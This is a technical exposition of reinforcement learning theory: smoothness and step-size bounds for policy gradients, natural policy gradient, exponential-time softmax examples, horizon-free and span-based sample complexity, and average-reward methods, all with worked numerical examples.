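At p = 0 the derivatives have two and three full powers of the effective horizon, so no general bound can have fewer.

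Derivatives this large also give accurate approximations only over a short distance. Starting from p = 0, the first-order approximation of the value at p = 0.001 is 90.1 and the second-order approximation is 91.1, while the true value is 91.0. At p = 0.01, the first-order approximation is 1 and the second-order approximation is 99, while the true value is 50.3. The Taylor series stops converging at p = (1−γ)/γ, or about 0.0101.

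A change of policy affects the rewards as well as the transitions, so Agarwal and colleagues apply the argument to state-action pairs, whose rewards are fixed. In each state, add up the absolute first derivatives of all the action probabilities, and let C₁ be an upper limit on this sum. Let C₂ be the same for the second derivatives. Their lemma is

|d²V/dα²| ≤ C₂/(1−γ)² + 2γC₁²/(1−γ)³.

To apply the bound to the two-state example, let staying and leaving be two actions that both give a reward of 1, and let p be the probability of leaving. Raising p lowers the probability of staying by the same amount, so C₁ = 2 and C₂ = 0. The bound is then 7.92 million, about four times the true second derivative at p = 0. A factor of two in this gap arises because the proof does not use the fact that the changes in probability cancel out, which means that only half the range of the values matters.

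### The policy gradient theorem

Suppose now that a policy has a whole vector θ of parameters. The policy gradient theorem, which goes back to Ronald Williams (1992) and Richard Sutton and colleagues (1999), gives the derivative of the value with respect to all of them at once:

∇V(s₀) = (1/(1−γ)) · E[ ∇log π(a|s) · Q(s,a) ].

The state s comes from the distribution d of discounted visits under the current policy, and the action a from the policy itself. The vector ∇log π(a|s), called the score, points in the direction that makes action a more likely. Changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits, but the formula contains no derivative of d because the Q-values already account for where each action leads. The advantage can replace Q as long as the probabilities in each state add up to 1 for every θ.

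The two-state example at p = 0 shows where the two powers of the effective horizon in the first derivative come from. Staying has a Q-value of 100 and leaving has a Q-value of 1. Leaving instead of staying therefore lowers the return by 99 per visit, and there are 100 discounted visits, so the derivative is −9,900.

The surrogate from the section on changes of policy is reliable for small changes because, by the theorem, it has the same slope as the true value at the old policy. For the machine at γ = 0.9, the surrogate predicted a change of −0.589 from always running it hard, which equals the derivative of the value with respect to the probability of running it hard.

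### How large a step is safe

Gradient ascent replaces θ by θ + η∇V, where η is the step size. Suppose the second derivative of the value never exceeds L in any direction, so that L is a smoothness constant. If g is the length of the gradient, one step raises the value by at least

ηg² − Lη²g²/2.

The guaranteed gain is positive for step sizes η below 2/L and largest at η = 1/L, where it equals g²/(2L). A larger smoothness constant L therefore means shorter steps and a smaller guaranteed gain from each.

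The usual way to turn parameters into probabilities is the softmax, which has one parameter per state and action and makes π(a|s) proportional to e^θ(s,a). For the softmax, C₁ is 2 and C₂ is 6, and the lemma gives

6/(1−γ)² + 8γ/(1−γ)³ ≤ 8/(1−γ)³.

At γ = 0.99, the smoothness constant is 8 million and the guaranteed step size is 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. At γ = 0.999, the step size is a thousand times smaller.

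For softmax policies, the third power comes from the analysis. Cesani, Papini and Restelli (2026), in *Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient is Nearly Minimax-Optimal*, state a bound with only the square of 1/(1−γ), which holds if the scores have bounded length and, on average, change at a bounded rate as the parameters change. One way to derive such a bound is to take the second derivative of the expected reward at step t. It involves the square of the sum of all scores up to that step, and the sum of their rates of change, which grows at most in proportion to t. Given the past, each score has mean zero, so scores at different steps are uncorrelated, and the expected square of their sum grows in proportion to t, not t². Adding up γ^t(t+1) over all steps gives 1/(1−γ)².

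The constant in this bound depends on the parameterization. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026) calculate that softmax scores have length at most √2 and change at a rate of at most 1. These values give a smoothness constant of 3/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.99, the constant is 30,000 and the guaranteed step size is 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. These limits don't apply to the two-state example, where the parameter was the probability p itself and the score for leaving, 1/p, grows without limit as p approaches zero.

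With softmax parameters, the two-state example is much smoother than either bound. As the parameter for leaving rises, the value falls from 100 towards 1 along an S-shaped curve, and the second derivative never exceeds about 19 in any direction. If the policy starts by tossing a fair coin between staying and leaving, exact gradient ascent needs the following number of iterations to come within 1 of the optimum:

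| Basis for the step size | Step size | Iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Bound with the third power | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.7 million |
| Bound with the square | 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 33,000 |
| Largest second derivative in this example | 0.0525 | 21 |

Kar and colleagues study agents that keep a learned summary of everything observed so far, in undiscounted episodes of H steps. Their smoothness constant grows as H³ because they allow all the scores in an episode to point in the same direction. The argument from uncorrelated scores also applies there and would reduce this growth to H². Their bound on the average squared gradient after K episodes would then grow as H³/√K instead of H^3.5/√K.

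### The sixth power

A smoothness constant can be used to show that the gradient eventually becomes small, but proving that the policy is then good takes a further argument, because the value isn't a concave function of the policy. Suppose an agent earns 1 only if it chooses correctly in two states in a row. Its value is 9/16 if it chooses correctly with probability 3/4 in each state, and 1/16 if that probability is 1/4. The policy halfway between these two has value 1/4, which is less than the average of their values, 5/16. In general, a non-concave function can have local maxima far below its global maximum.

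The performance difference lemma rules these out, provided the agent's starting states cover the state space. Let μ be the distribution of starting states during training, and let π* be an optimal policy. The loss of the current policy is the sum of its advantages over the states that π* visits. The gradient contains the same advantages, but weighted by the visits of the current policy. Let m be the largest ratio, over all states, between the share of time π* spends in a state and that state's probability under μ. Since the current policy spends at least a share 1−γ of its discounted time in its starting state, changing from one set of weights to the other costs at most a factor of m/(1−γ). When the parameters are the action probabilities themselves,

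loss ≤ (m/(1−γ)) · (largest increase that the gradient predicts for any other policy).

Agarwal and colleagues combine this with a standard result for gradient ascent. After T steps of size 1/L, the smallest squared gradient so far is at most 2L times the initial loss divided by T. Because the action probabilities have to stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, the algorithm moves back to the nearest valid policy after each step. The number of steps sufficient for a loss of ε is

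T = 64γSAm² / ((1−γ)⁶ε²).

The six powers have these origins:

| Part of the argument | Powers of 1/(1−γ) |
|---|---|
| Smoothness constant | 3 |
| Initial loss of up to 1/(1−γ) | 1 |
| Turning a small gradient into a small loss, squared | 2 |

For 100 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the bound is 3.2 × 10¹⁶ steps even in the best case, m = 1. Policy iteration reaches the same accuracy in 461 rounds, each of which also requires one exact policy evaluation. The bound multiplies several worst cases that need not occur together. For example, a policy that spends little time in a state can't also have the largest possible gradient there. Agarwal and colleagues do not give a lower bound on the power of 1/(1−γ).

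"On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods" shows that some dependence on coverage is unavoidable for methods that judge a policy by its gradient. Its example is a corridor in which the agent starts at one end and the only reward is at the other. One of four actions moves forward and the other three move back, and γ is chosen so that the effective horizon roughly equals the corridor's length. If every state's forward action has a probability below 1/4, the agent almost never reaches the reward, and the gradient is tiny. At γ = 0.999 the corridor has 1,001 states. The gradient and the second derivative are then below 10⁻¹¹⁹, although the policy's value is at least 125 below the optimal value of 368. Both derivatives are useless to a computer that rounds numbers to 16 digits. Because training starts from a single state, the mismatch coefficient m is infinite, and so is the upper bound on the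 number of steps. Algorithms that explore deliberately, such as E³, solve the corridor with a polynomial amount of experience.

### Softmax policies and vanishing probabilities

With softmax parameters, good coverage isn't enough. The derivative with respect to the parameter of action a in state s is

(1/(1−γ)) · d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s,a).

The factor π(a|s) shrinks the gradient toward zero when the policy rarely takes an action, even if that action is the best one. Agarwal and colleagues proved that gradient ascent with steps of at most (1−γ)³/8 still converges to an optimal policy if μ gives every state positive probability. They gave no rate and conjectured that convergence can be exponentially slow.

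To obtain a rate, they add a penalty that grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. This log barrier has a weight λ. Wherever the gradient of the penalized objective is small enough, every action with a positive advantage has a probability of at least 1/(2A), so π(a|s) can no longer hide a good action. The remaining loss is at most 2λm/(1−γ). Choosing λ so that this equals ε leads to a bound of

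320·S²A²m² / ((1−γ)⁶ε²)

steps. Two of the six powers now come from λ, which has to be proportional to (1−γ)ε, and three again come from smoothness. With the square bound on the second derivative, the same proof would give a fifth power. The more common entropy bonus also favours random policies, but it stays bounded as probabilities go to zero, and the proof doesn't work for it.

### Natural policy gradient

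The natural policy gradient, which Kakade introduced in 2001, multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix before taking a step. This matrix is the average, over the states and actions the policy visits, of the score vector times its transpose. It measures how much a change in each parameter alters the policy's behaviour. If the matrix is not invertible, the algorithm uses a generalized inverse.

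For a softmax policy the two updates differ as follows:

| Method | Change in the parameter of action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | η/(1−γ) · d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s,a) |
| Natural policy gradient | η/(1−γ) · A(s,a) |

Multiplying by the inverse, which is called preconditioning in optimization, removes the two factors that can slow progress. The rate at which an action's parameter changes no longer depends on how often the agent visits the state or how likely it is to take the action. The update multiplies each action's probability by e^(ηA(s,a)/(1−γ)) and then rescales the probabilities in each state so that they add up to 1.

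Agarwal and colleagues prove that after T iterations from the uniform policy the loss is at most

log A/(ηT) + 1/((1−γ)²T).

If η is at least (1−γ)² log A, the first term is no larger than the second, so 2/((1−γ)²ε) iterations are enough. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, this is 20,000 iterations, regardless of the number of states and actions or the starting distribution.

The proof doesn't use a smoothness constant, so there is no upper limit on η. By the performance difference lemma, the loss in each iteration splits into two parts. The first is the decrease in KL divergence between the optimal policy and the current policy, divided by η. The decreases telescope over the iterations, so their sum is at most the initial divergence, which is at most log A. The second part is at most 1/(1−γ) times the improvement in value during that iteration. The improvements sum to at most 1/(1−γ), so the second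 part contributes at most 1/(1−γ)² in total.

In the two-state example with the same coin-tossing start, the algorithm needs about 115 iterations to come within 1 of the optimum when it uses the smallest step size the theorem recommends. With η = 1, it needs only one. As η grows, the update approaches policy iteration, where the greedy action immediately gets all the probability. This suggests the slow 1/T rate is not inherent. According to *Finite-Time Analysis of the Natural Policy Gradient in Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Barua and Khodadadian, 2026), several groups have since proved that the loss of the discounted algorithm shrinks geometrically if the step size grows from one iteration to the next, and one group proved this even for a constant step size. Barua and Khodadadian extend part of the theory to episodes of H steps with a separate policy for each step. With a constant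 step size, their bound is H log A/(ηT) + H²/T, and they don't know whether the square of H is necessary. If each step size is at least H/(H−1) times the previous one, the loss shrinks geometrically, at best by a factor of 1 − 1/H per iteration.

In large problems nobody can compute all the advantages, so Agarwal and colleagues also analyse a version that fits a linear function to the Q-values in each iteration. Let e be the root-mean-square error from fitting to a limited sample, measured on the states and actions of the current policy. It contributes a term of order e/(1−γ)^(3/2) to the final loss, times a constant that depends on the number of actions and the quality of the coverage. In approximate value iteration, the factor on the worst-case error is 1/(1−γ)^2. If the linear method's error can be bounded on the states that a good comparison policy visits, its factor is only 1/(1−γ).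 The extra half power again comes from changing from one distribution of states to another.

### A chain that takes exponentially long

Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, confirmed the conjecture that softmax gradient ascent without a penalty can be extremely slow. For a suitable MDP with at most three actions per state, it needs at least

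(c₁/η) · S^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

iterations before its average loss over all states falls to 0.07. Rewards lie between −1 and 1 here, and the optimal values of the important states are not far below 1, so this is only moderate accuracy. The constants c₁ and c₂ are positive and do not depend on the MDP, but Li and colleagues do not compute them. The theorem requires that

- γ is above 0.96,
- η is below (1−γ)²/5, which is 0.00002 at γ = 0.99,
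- S is at least a constant times 1/(1−γ)⁶, or 10¹² at γ = 0.99.

Everything else favours the algorithm. The gradients are exact, the initial policy gives all actions equal probability, and training starts from all states equally often. The coverage ratio m is therefore at most S, so poor coverage can't explain an exponential number of iterations.

The important states form a chain of fewer than 20 at γ = 0.99. In the two lowest states, the agent has to choose a reward of nearly 1 over one of nearly −1. In each higher state, it has three options. It can quit, which ends the process with a reward of about 0.5, or continue down the chain without an immediate reward. The third action gives a slightly smaller reward than quitting and usually ends the process too, but with a small probability it moves the agent two places down the chain. The best choice in these higher states is always to continue,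 which leads to the reward of nearly 1 at the bottom.

At first, the policy still chooses poorly in the lower states, so continuing is worth less than quitting, and gradient ascent correctly lowers the probability of continuing in all the higher states. Once the policy chooses well in a state, the third action becomes attractive two states up, but continuing is not the best action there until the policy also chooses well in the state in between. By then, the probability of continuing is so small that the factor π(a|s) makes the gradient nearly zero. Li and colleagues show that the time to learn a good choice in each state is at least about the 1.5th power of the time it took two states below.

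The two lowest states take about S/η iterations because they exist in many copies, each with its own parameters and only a tiny share of the visits. For S = 10¹² and η = 10⁻⁵, that is 10¹⁷ iterations, ignoring constants. Two places up the chain it is 10²⁵·⁵, then 10³⁸, then 10⁵⁷. The exponent grows geometrically along the chain, and the chain's length is proportional to the effective horizon, so the number of iterations is doubly exponential in the effective horizon.

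An earlier upper bound by Jincheng Mei and colleagues (2020) grows only as 1/ε, but it also contains the inverse square of the smallest probability that an optimal action has during training. On this chain that probability becomes so small that the bound is enormous as well.

The result concerns one algorithm rather than the difficulty of the chain. Natural policy gradient, which lacks the factor π(a|s), reaches the same accuracy in fewer than 600,000 iterations at γ = 0.99. Gradient ascent with a log barrier needs a number of iterations polynomial in S and 1/(1−γ). Li and colleagues conclude that their result helps explain the practical advantage of TRPO and PPO, which derive from the natural gradient. This conclusion goes further than the theorem, because both algorithms use estimated advantages and limited steps, which the bound of 600,000 does not account for.

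It is unclear how often anything similar happens in practice. The rewards are finely tuned so that the best action looks bad for as long as possible. A trillion states with separate parameters are also a poor model of a neural network, where learning in one state changes the policy in similar ones. The theorem doesn't cover larger or adaptive step sizes either. But the basic situation is ordinary. An action that helps only after the agent has learned some later skill will often look worse at first, and an agent that has nearly stopped trying it will be slow to learn when this changes. With sampled gradients, the agent may never try the action again.

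### Gradients from sampled runs

The gradients so far have been exact, but in practice an agent estimates them from runs of its current policy. It can do this without bias by treating γ as a survival probability and ending each run with probability 1−γ after every step. The agent then multiplies each reward by the sum of the scores of all actions taken up to that point, and adds up these products.

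Such estimates are very noisy. Cesani and colleagues bound the variance of an estimate from a single run by 4R²G²/(1−γ)³, where R is the largest absolute reward and G the largest length of a score. The exponent is 3 because the sum of the scores after t steps has a typical length of order √t. Adding up about 1/(1−γ) rewards with such weights gives something of order 1/(1−γ)^(3/2), and the variance scales as its square. For a softmax policy with rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound allows a standard deviation of up to about 2,800.

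When each step uses an independent batch of runs, the number of runs in the known bounds grows as 1/ε³. Cesani and colleagues reduce this to 1/ε² by reusing old estimates, much as variance-reduced Q-learning does. After each step, they estimate the gradients of the new and previous policies from the same runs and add the difference to the old estimate. Because only one of the policies generated each run, they weight the run by how likely it is under the policy whose gradient they are estimating. These weights can become very large over long runs, but drawing half of the runs from each policy keeps every weight at or below 2. Earlier methods had reached 1/ε² only by using second derivatives or the Fisher matrix.

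Their theorem, from October 2026, requires a number of runs of order

χ³R² / ((1−γ)⁴ε²),

ignoring logarithms. The constant χ states how well a small gradient guarantees a small loss. The corresponding lower bound is R²/((1−γ)²ε²), so the power of ε is settled and the power of the effective horizon is not. Since each run lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, the bounds on the number of steps have the fifth and the third power. The lower one agrees with the third power for a simulator. For γ = 0.99, R = χ = 1 and ε = 1, the bounds are 10¹⁰ and 10⁶ steps, up to constants.

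The fourth power in the upper bound comes from balancing two sources of error. The first is the variance of a single run, which contributes a third power. The second is how fast a reweighted estimate can change when the policy changes, which Cesani and colleagues bound with a fifth power. The proof multiplies the two and takes the square root, which gives (3+5)/2 = 4, so a better bound on either would improve the result.

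χ is a bigger source of uncertainty because it can contain further powers of the horizon. The earlier argument, which used action probabilities as parameters, related the loss to the gradient by a factor of m/(1−γ). If χ were that size, cubing it would add three more powers of 1/(1−γ). For softmax policies without a penalty or a limit on the parameters, no finite χ works in general, since the gradient can vanish at bad policies. The theorem accounts for this with an extra term in the loss that more data can't remove. The paper's experiments covered two small control tasks, balancing a pole and making a simulated swimmer move, and the best variant needed fewer runs than plain policy gradient on both.

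## From 2020: bounds without the effective horizon

The third-power lower bound relies on MDPs in which a rare event decides whether the agent gains or loses about 1/(1−γ). Many long-horizon problems are easier, and since 2020 theorists have proved bounds for them with fewer powers of the horizon, sometimes with none. Some of these bounds assume a limit on the total reward an agent can collect, however long it acts. Others use the span, the difference in value between the best and worst states, which can stay small as γ approaches 1.

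### A cap on the total reward

In 2018 Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal asked whether long problems are still harder than short ones when both offer the same total reward. In their setting, an agent acts in episodes of T steps without discounting. Rewards are never negative and sum to at most 1 in every possible episode, and the transition probabilities are the same at every step. According to *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021), Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes needed to find an ε-optimal policy grows polynomially with T, even for a fixed number of states and actions.

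Most earlier work had instead limited each reward to 1/T. This also caps the total at 1, but it excludes tasks that give a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal. Dividing all rewards by T lets an algorithm designed for small rewards handle such a task, but the algorithm must then find a policy within ε/T of optimal. The leading term of its bound therefore grows from SA/ε² to SAT²/ε² episodes, a factor of a million for T = 1,000.

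A rough calculation suggests that this factor is avoidable. Suppose the agent runs one policy for K episodes and then estimates the policy's value from the data. If an episode visits some state-action pair w times on average, the data contain about Kw samples of that pair. With a standard deviation of σ for the value of the next state, the estimated average is off by about σ/√(Kw). The policy incurs this error w times per episode, so the pair contributes √(wσ²/K) to the total error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the contributions of all SA pairs add up to at most

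√(SA/K) · √(Σ wσ²).

The sum under the second root is the variance of the return, by the same argument as in Sobel's equation. It is at most 1/4 because the return lies between 0 and 1, so the error is at most about √(SA/(4K)) for any T. A longer episode repeats each error more often, but it also provides more samples of each pair.

A proof has to cover all policies at once, including those that the agent has never tried. Ruosong Wang and colleagues managed this in 2020 and refuted the conjecture. They cover the space of possible MDPs with a fine grid, take the optimal policies of every MDP on the grid, and evaluate all these policies with shared data. The grid has to become finer as T grows, but only the logarithm of the number of policies enters the bound. The number of episodes is polynomial in SA/ε and grows with the cube of log T, so going from a thousand steps to a million multiplies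 it by eight. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient. Zihan Zhang, Xiangyang Ji and Simon Du soon found an efficient one that needs about

SA/ε² + S²A/ε

episodes, up to logarithms that still include log T. For 100 states, 5 actions and ε = 0.01, each of the two terms is 5 million.

Ren, Li and colleagues (2021) proved similar bounds in *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning* for an agent that learns only from recorded data. If every state-action pair makes up at least a fraction d of the data from K episodes, the plug-in method estimates the value of a fixed policy to within about 1/√(Kd). When all pairs are equally common, d is 1/(SA) and this becomes √(SA/K), as in the rough calculation.

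### Removing the logarithm

Li, Wang and Yang removed T from the bound altogether. Their algorithm needs

(SA)^O(S) · log(1/δ) / ε⁵

episodes, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. One ingredient is the use of stationary policies, which ignore how much time is left. There are only A^S deterministic ones, however long the episode is.

A stationary policy can be much worse than the best policy for an episode of fixed length T. In an example adapted from the paper, staying in a state gives a reward of 1/(2T) per step, while leaving gives 1/2 once and ends all further rewards. The best policy stays until the last step and then leaves, which gives a total of almost 1. A deterministic stationary policy either never leaves or leaves at once, and gets 1/2 in both cases. A stationary policy that leaves at random, with the best fixed probability at each step, gets only about 0.65. The algorithm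 therefore can't just search the stationary policies. The proof uses stationary policies to approximate how time-dependent policies behave, relying on a link between values in episodes and discounted values.

The term (SA)^S makes the bound large. For 10 states and 2 actions, it is about 10¹³, a size that the cube of log T reaches only when T has more than 9,000 digits. With a simulator, fewer samples are needed, of order S⁶A⁴·log(1/δ)/ε³ batches of T samples each. In 2022 Zhang, Ji and Du found a polynomial-time algorithm that works without a simulator and needs about S⁹A³/ε² episodes.

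In July 2026 Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, obtained the right leading term. They bound the regret, which is the total reward that the agent loses over K episodes compared with the best policy. Up to logarithms that do not involve T, it is at most

√(SAK) + S⁸A³.

No algorithm can improve on the first term by more than logarithmic factors, even when each episode has just one step. In the limit of many episodes, long problems are therefore no harder than one-step problems with the same total reward.

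Much of the difficulty comes from the optimal values' dependence on the number of steps left. The estimated transition probabilities have to give accurate averages for T different value functions, and a direct argument introduces a dependence on log T. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues use the fact that optimal values never increase as the number of remaining steps falls. If values are rounded to multiples of 0.01, each state's value can change at most 100 times in an episode, so 10 states give at most 1,001 different rounded value functions, even if T is a billion. Plain rounding can create variance that the original values did not have, so the actual proof treats values close to the average separately.

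For realistic T, the older bound with the logarithm is much better. With 10 states and 2 actions, the new bound's second term, S⁸A³, is 800 million. The loss per episode is at most 1, so the new bound is uninformative for fewer than 800 million episodes, and its first term dominates only after about 3 × 10¹⁶ episodes. For episodes of a million steps, the older bound's second term, S²A·log T, is about 2,800, and its leading term is at most 14 times that of the new bound.

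### Episodes and samples

All these bounds count episodes, and an episode of T steps contains T samples. Li, Wang and Yang note that every algorithm needs at least on the order of T samples to find a good policy.

In the two-state example, suppose state 1 pays 1/T per step and the process leaves it with a probability of about 1/T at each step. Estimating its value to within ten percent still takes about 100 departures, which means about 100 episodes whatever T is, but about 100T samples. The cap on the total reward removes the two powers of the horizon that come from the units of the error. The third remains in the number of samples because episodes get longer as T grows.

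The transition probabilities also have to stay the same throughout the episode. If they can differ from step to step, there are T times as many to learn, and the number of episodes has to grow with T. Ren and colleagues also warn that results can't always be translated by replacing T with 1/(1−γ). For example, the absorbing-state argument from the discounted case doesn't directly apply to episodes, where the values change with the time left.

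### Large values that differ little

The span gives better bounds without changing the rewards, which again lie between 0 and 1. Adding a constant to the value of every state changes no decision, so only differences between values should matter. In the two-state example, let the process return from state 0 to state 1 with probability q at each step. Subtracting the two Bellman equations gives

V(1) − V(0) = 1 / (1 − γ(1−p−q)).

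For p = 0.01 and q = 0.1:

| γ | V(1) | V(0) | Span |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 91.7 | 83.3 | 8.4 |
| 0.999 | 909.9 | 900.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.9999 | 9,091.7 | 9,082.7 | 9.1 |

The values grow with the effective horizon, but their difference never exceeds 1/(p+q), or about 9.1. In the long run the process spends 10/11 of its time in state 1, so its average reward ρ is 10/11 per step. Each value is roughly ρ/(1−γ) plus the state's bias, which is the expected total by which the rewards from that state exceed ρ per step. Let H be the span of the optimal policy's bias.

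Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, proved that with a simulator about

SAH / ((1−γ)²ε²)

samples are enough to find an ε-optimal policy, provided that H is at most 1/(1−γ) and ε at most H. The MDP must also be weakly communicating. This means that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. With H = 10 and γ = 0.999, the bound is a hundred times smaller than the third-power bound.

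The saving comes from the variance of the return. The third-power proof allows this variance to be of order 1/(1−γ)². Zurek and Chen apply Sobel's equation to blocks of H steps instead of single steps. Within one block the rewards add up to at most H, and the value of the state at its end varies by at most about 2H. The variance from one block is therefore of order H². The effective horizon contains about 1/((1−γ)H) blocks, so the total is of order

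H² · 1/((1−γ)H) = H/(1−γ).

Blocks of one step would give only H²/(1−γ), because the value at the end of each step could still vary by 2H. With much longer blocks, the rewards inside each block could vary too much. In the example with returns, the variance is about 60 at γ = 0.99 and about 700 at γ = 0.999. It grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon, whereas the general upper bound of 1/(4(1−γ)²) rises from 2,500 to 250,000.

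The estimated optimal policy adds a difficulty because its values may have a larger span than those of the true optimal policy. Zurek and Chen bound its variance in terms of H and how far the policy falls short of the optimum. This unknown shortfall then appears on both sides of an inequality, which they solve.

### Average reward by way of discounting

Many tasks, such as running a communication network, have no natural discount factor. The aim is then to maximize the long-run average reward per step, and ε is the allowed loss in that average. A discounted method can still solve such a problem if γ is close enough to 1.

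Suppose a policy π loses at most E in discounted value from every state. Averaged over the states that π visits in the long run, its discounted value is exactly ρ_π/(1−γ), where ρ_π is its average reward. The optimal discounted values are at least ρ*/(1−γ) − H, where ρ* is the best average reward. Therefore

ρ_π/(1−γ) ≥ ρ*/(1−γ) − H − E, and so ρ* − ρ_π ≤ (1−γ)(H + E).

With 1/(1−γ) = H/ε and E = H, the loss in average reward is at most 2ε. The permitted discounted error H equals ε/(1−γ), which is large in absolute terms. Putting both choices into the span bound gives

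SA · H · (H/ε)² / H² = SAH/ε²

samples, and the effective horizon has cancelled out. The third-power bound would have left SA·(H/ε)³/H² = SAH/ε³, which was the best result of this type before.

For H = 10 and ε = 0.01, the effective horizon is 1,000 and the discounted error may be as large as 10, so theorems that allow only discounted errors up to 1 do not cover this case. At an error of 10, the span bound requires about 100,000 samples per state-action pair, compared with 10 million for the third-power bound.

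Zurek and Chen's 2024 bound of SAH/ε² matched the known lower bound up to logarithms. One of these was a logarithm of 1/ε, which their bracketing proof of November 2026 removed. With n samples per pair, Zurek and Chen choose

1/(1−γ) = √(nH / log(8SA/δ))

and guarantee a loss in average reward of at most 802·√(H·log(8SA/δ)/n). The growth rate is now exact, but the constant is again large. For 100 states, 5 actions, H = 10, δ = 0.05 and a billion samples per pair, the formula picks an effective horizon of about 30,000 and guarantees a loss of at most 0.27, when no policy can earn more than 1 per step.

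### Choosing γ without knowing H

The formula for γ contains H, which is usually unknown. An upper bound on H is enough, but a bound ten times too high requires ten times as many samples. Estimating H first doesn't work in general, because no algorithm can find it to within a constant factor using a number of samples polynomial in S, A and H.

A simple alternative is to set the effective horizon to √n. The reduction still works, but the term (1−γ)H in the loss becomes H/√n, so the number of samples grows with H² instead of H. One can also solve the estimated MDP directly for the average reward, without discounting. In 2026 Zurek and Chen showed that this needs about SAD/ε² samples, where D is the diameter of the MDP. The diameter is the longest expected travel time from any state to any other, using the fastest policy for each pair.

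H never exceeds D, because an agent in the worst state can reach the best one in at most D steps on average and loses at most 1 unit of reward per step on the way. D can be much larger than H. In the example with returns, getting from state 1 to state 0 takes 100 steps on average, so D is 100, while H is 9.1. D counts this slow trip even though making it would not benefit the agent.

| Method | Samples, ignoring logarithms | What the learner must know |
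|---|---|---|
| Discounting with 1/(1−γ) of order H/ε | SAH/ε² | A good upper limit on H |
| Discounting with 1/(1−γ) = √n | SAH²/ε² | Nothing |
| No discounting | SAD/ε² | Nothing |
| Several discount factors and a test | SAH/ε² | Nothing |

The method in the last row, from a separate 2025 paper by Zurek and Chen, tries about log n discount factors and selects one with a statistical test. It achieves the best rate without estimating H, though with extra logarithmic factors.

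The constants can matter more than the difference between H and D. The guarantee without discounting is 54·√(D·log(24S³A/δ)/n). For 100 states, 5 actions and δ = 0.05, it is better than the guarantee with discounting unless D is more than about 115 times H.

### Relative Q-learning

Q-learning can also profit from ignoring the common constant. Devraj and Meyn (2020), in *Q-learning with Uniformly Bounded Variance*, blame its slowness at high γ on the effort of estimating ρ*/(1−γ), a large number that has no influence on the policy. Their relative Q-learning subtracts a multiple of one reference entry from every target:

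r(s,a) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − c·Q(s₀,a₀).

If every entry is too high by 10 and γ is 0.99, a full step towards the ordinary target reduces the error only to 9.9, as in value iteration. With c = 1, the subtracted entry is also too high by 10, so the target is off by only −0.1. In the example with returns, using state 1 as the reference, the entries settle at about 0.9 and −7.5. At γ = 0.9999 they would be 0.9 and −8.2, whereas the ordinary values exceed 9,000. The entries differ by the same amount as in ordinary Q-learning, so the choice of actions is the same.

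To compare the methods, Devraj and Meyn multiply the squared error after n updates by n and take the limit as n grows. This limit grows as 1/(1−γ)² for ordinary Q-learning with a well-tuned step size, but only as 1/(1−λγ)² for the relative version, where λ is below 1 and measures how slowly the process forgets its starting state under the optimal policy. In the example, λ is 1−p−q = 0.89, so the factor is at most 83, compared with 10,000 for ordinary Q-learning at γ = 0.99 and a million at γ = 0.999.

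The theorem requires a unique optimal policy and data from a single process that keeps returning to every state-action pair. It describes the error in the limit as the number of updates grows. Devraj and Meyn conjecture a similar bound for a finite number of updates, and in their simulations the limit predicted the error well after as few as 1,000 updates.

They explain that their result doesn't contradict the third-power lower bound because that bound applies to estimating Q*, which they no longer do. This explanation is incomplete, since finding a good policy also requires the third power. The results are also consistent because the process in the hard MDPs almost never moves between good and bad states, so λ is close to 1 and 1/(1−λγ) is nearly as large as the effective horizon.

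### Policy gradient for the average reward

A policy's average reward is the limit of (1−γ)V as γ approaches 1. The discounted theory of policy gradients does not carry over to average reward through this limit, because its bounds become infinite. When the parameters are the action probabilities, the discounted value has a smoothness constant of 2γA/(1−γ)³. Multiplying by 1−γ gives 2γA/(1−γ)², which still grows with the square of the effective horizon.

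*On the Global Convergence of Policy Gradient in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Shufaro and colleagues, 2024) therefore bounds the smoothness of the average reward directly. The matrix I − P_π has no inverse because it sends every constant vector to zero. Subtracting from each vector its average over all states removes the constants, and the resulting matrix has an inverse, which replaces the resolvent. If the size of this inverse is at most C for every policy, the smoothness constant is at most of order A·C³. The third power arises for the same reason as in the discounted case.

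C is finite if, under every policy, the process can get from any state to any other and doesn't move through the states in a fixed cycle. The example with returns shows why some such condition is necessary. Its average reward is q/(p+q), and the second derivative with respect to p is

2q/(p+q)³,

which is about 150 for p = 0.01 and q = 0.1. Without returns, q is 0. The average reward from state 1 is then 1 if p is exactly 0, and 0 for every positive p, however small. A function with such a jump has no smoothness constant at all.

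Under this condition, Kumar and colleagues prove that the loss after k steps of gradient ascent is at most of order 1/k. Their constants depend on C and on how much the optimal and current policies differ in the share of time they spend in each state. When they apply the same analysis to discounted rewards, the bound on the number of steps still contains the fifth power of 1/(1−γ). According to *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (2025), nearly all work on average rewards assumes smoothness or borrows it from the discounted case. The same paper notes that the known proof doesn't cover processes that merely end up in the same group of states wherever they start.

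*Sharp Convergence and Sample Complexity of Policy Mirror Descent for Average-Reward MDPs* (Arda and Eryilmaz, 2026) studies a family of methods that includes the natural policy gradient. With exact action values and suitably growing step sizes, each iteration multiplies the bound on the loss by 1 − 1/χ, where χ is the largest ratio, over all states and iterations, of the share of time the optimal policy spends in a state to the share the current policy spends there. In the discounted case, starting often enough in every state limits such a ratio, but the long-run average does not depend on the starting state, so the limit has to come from the MDP itself.

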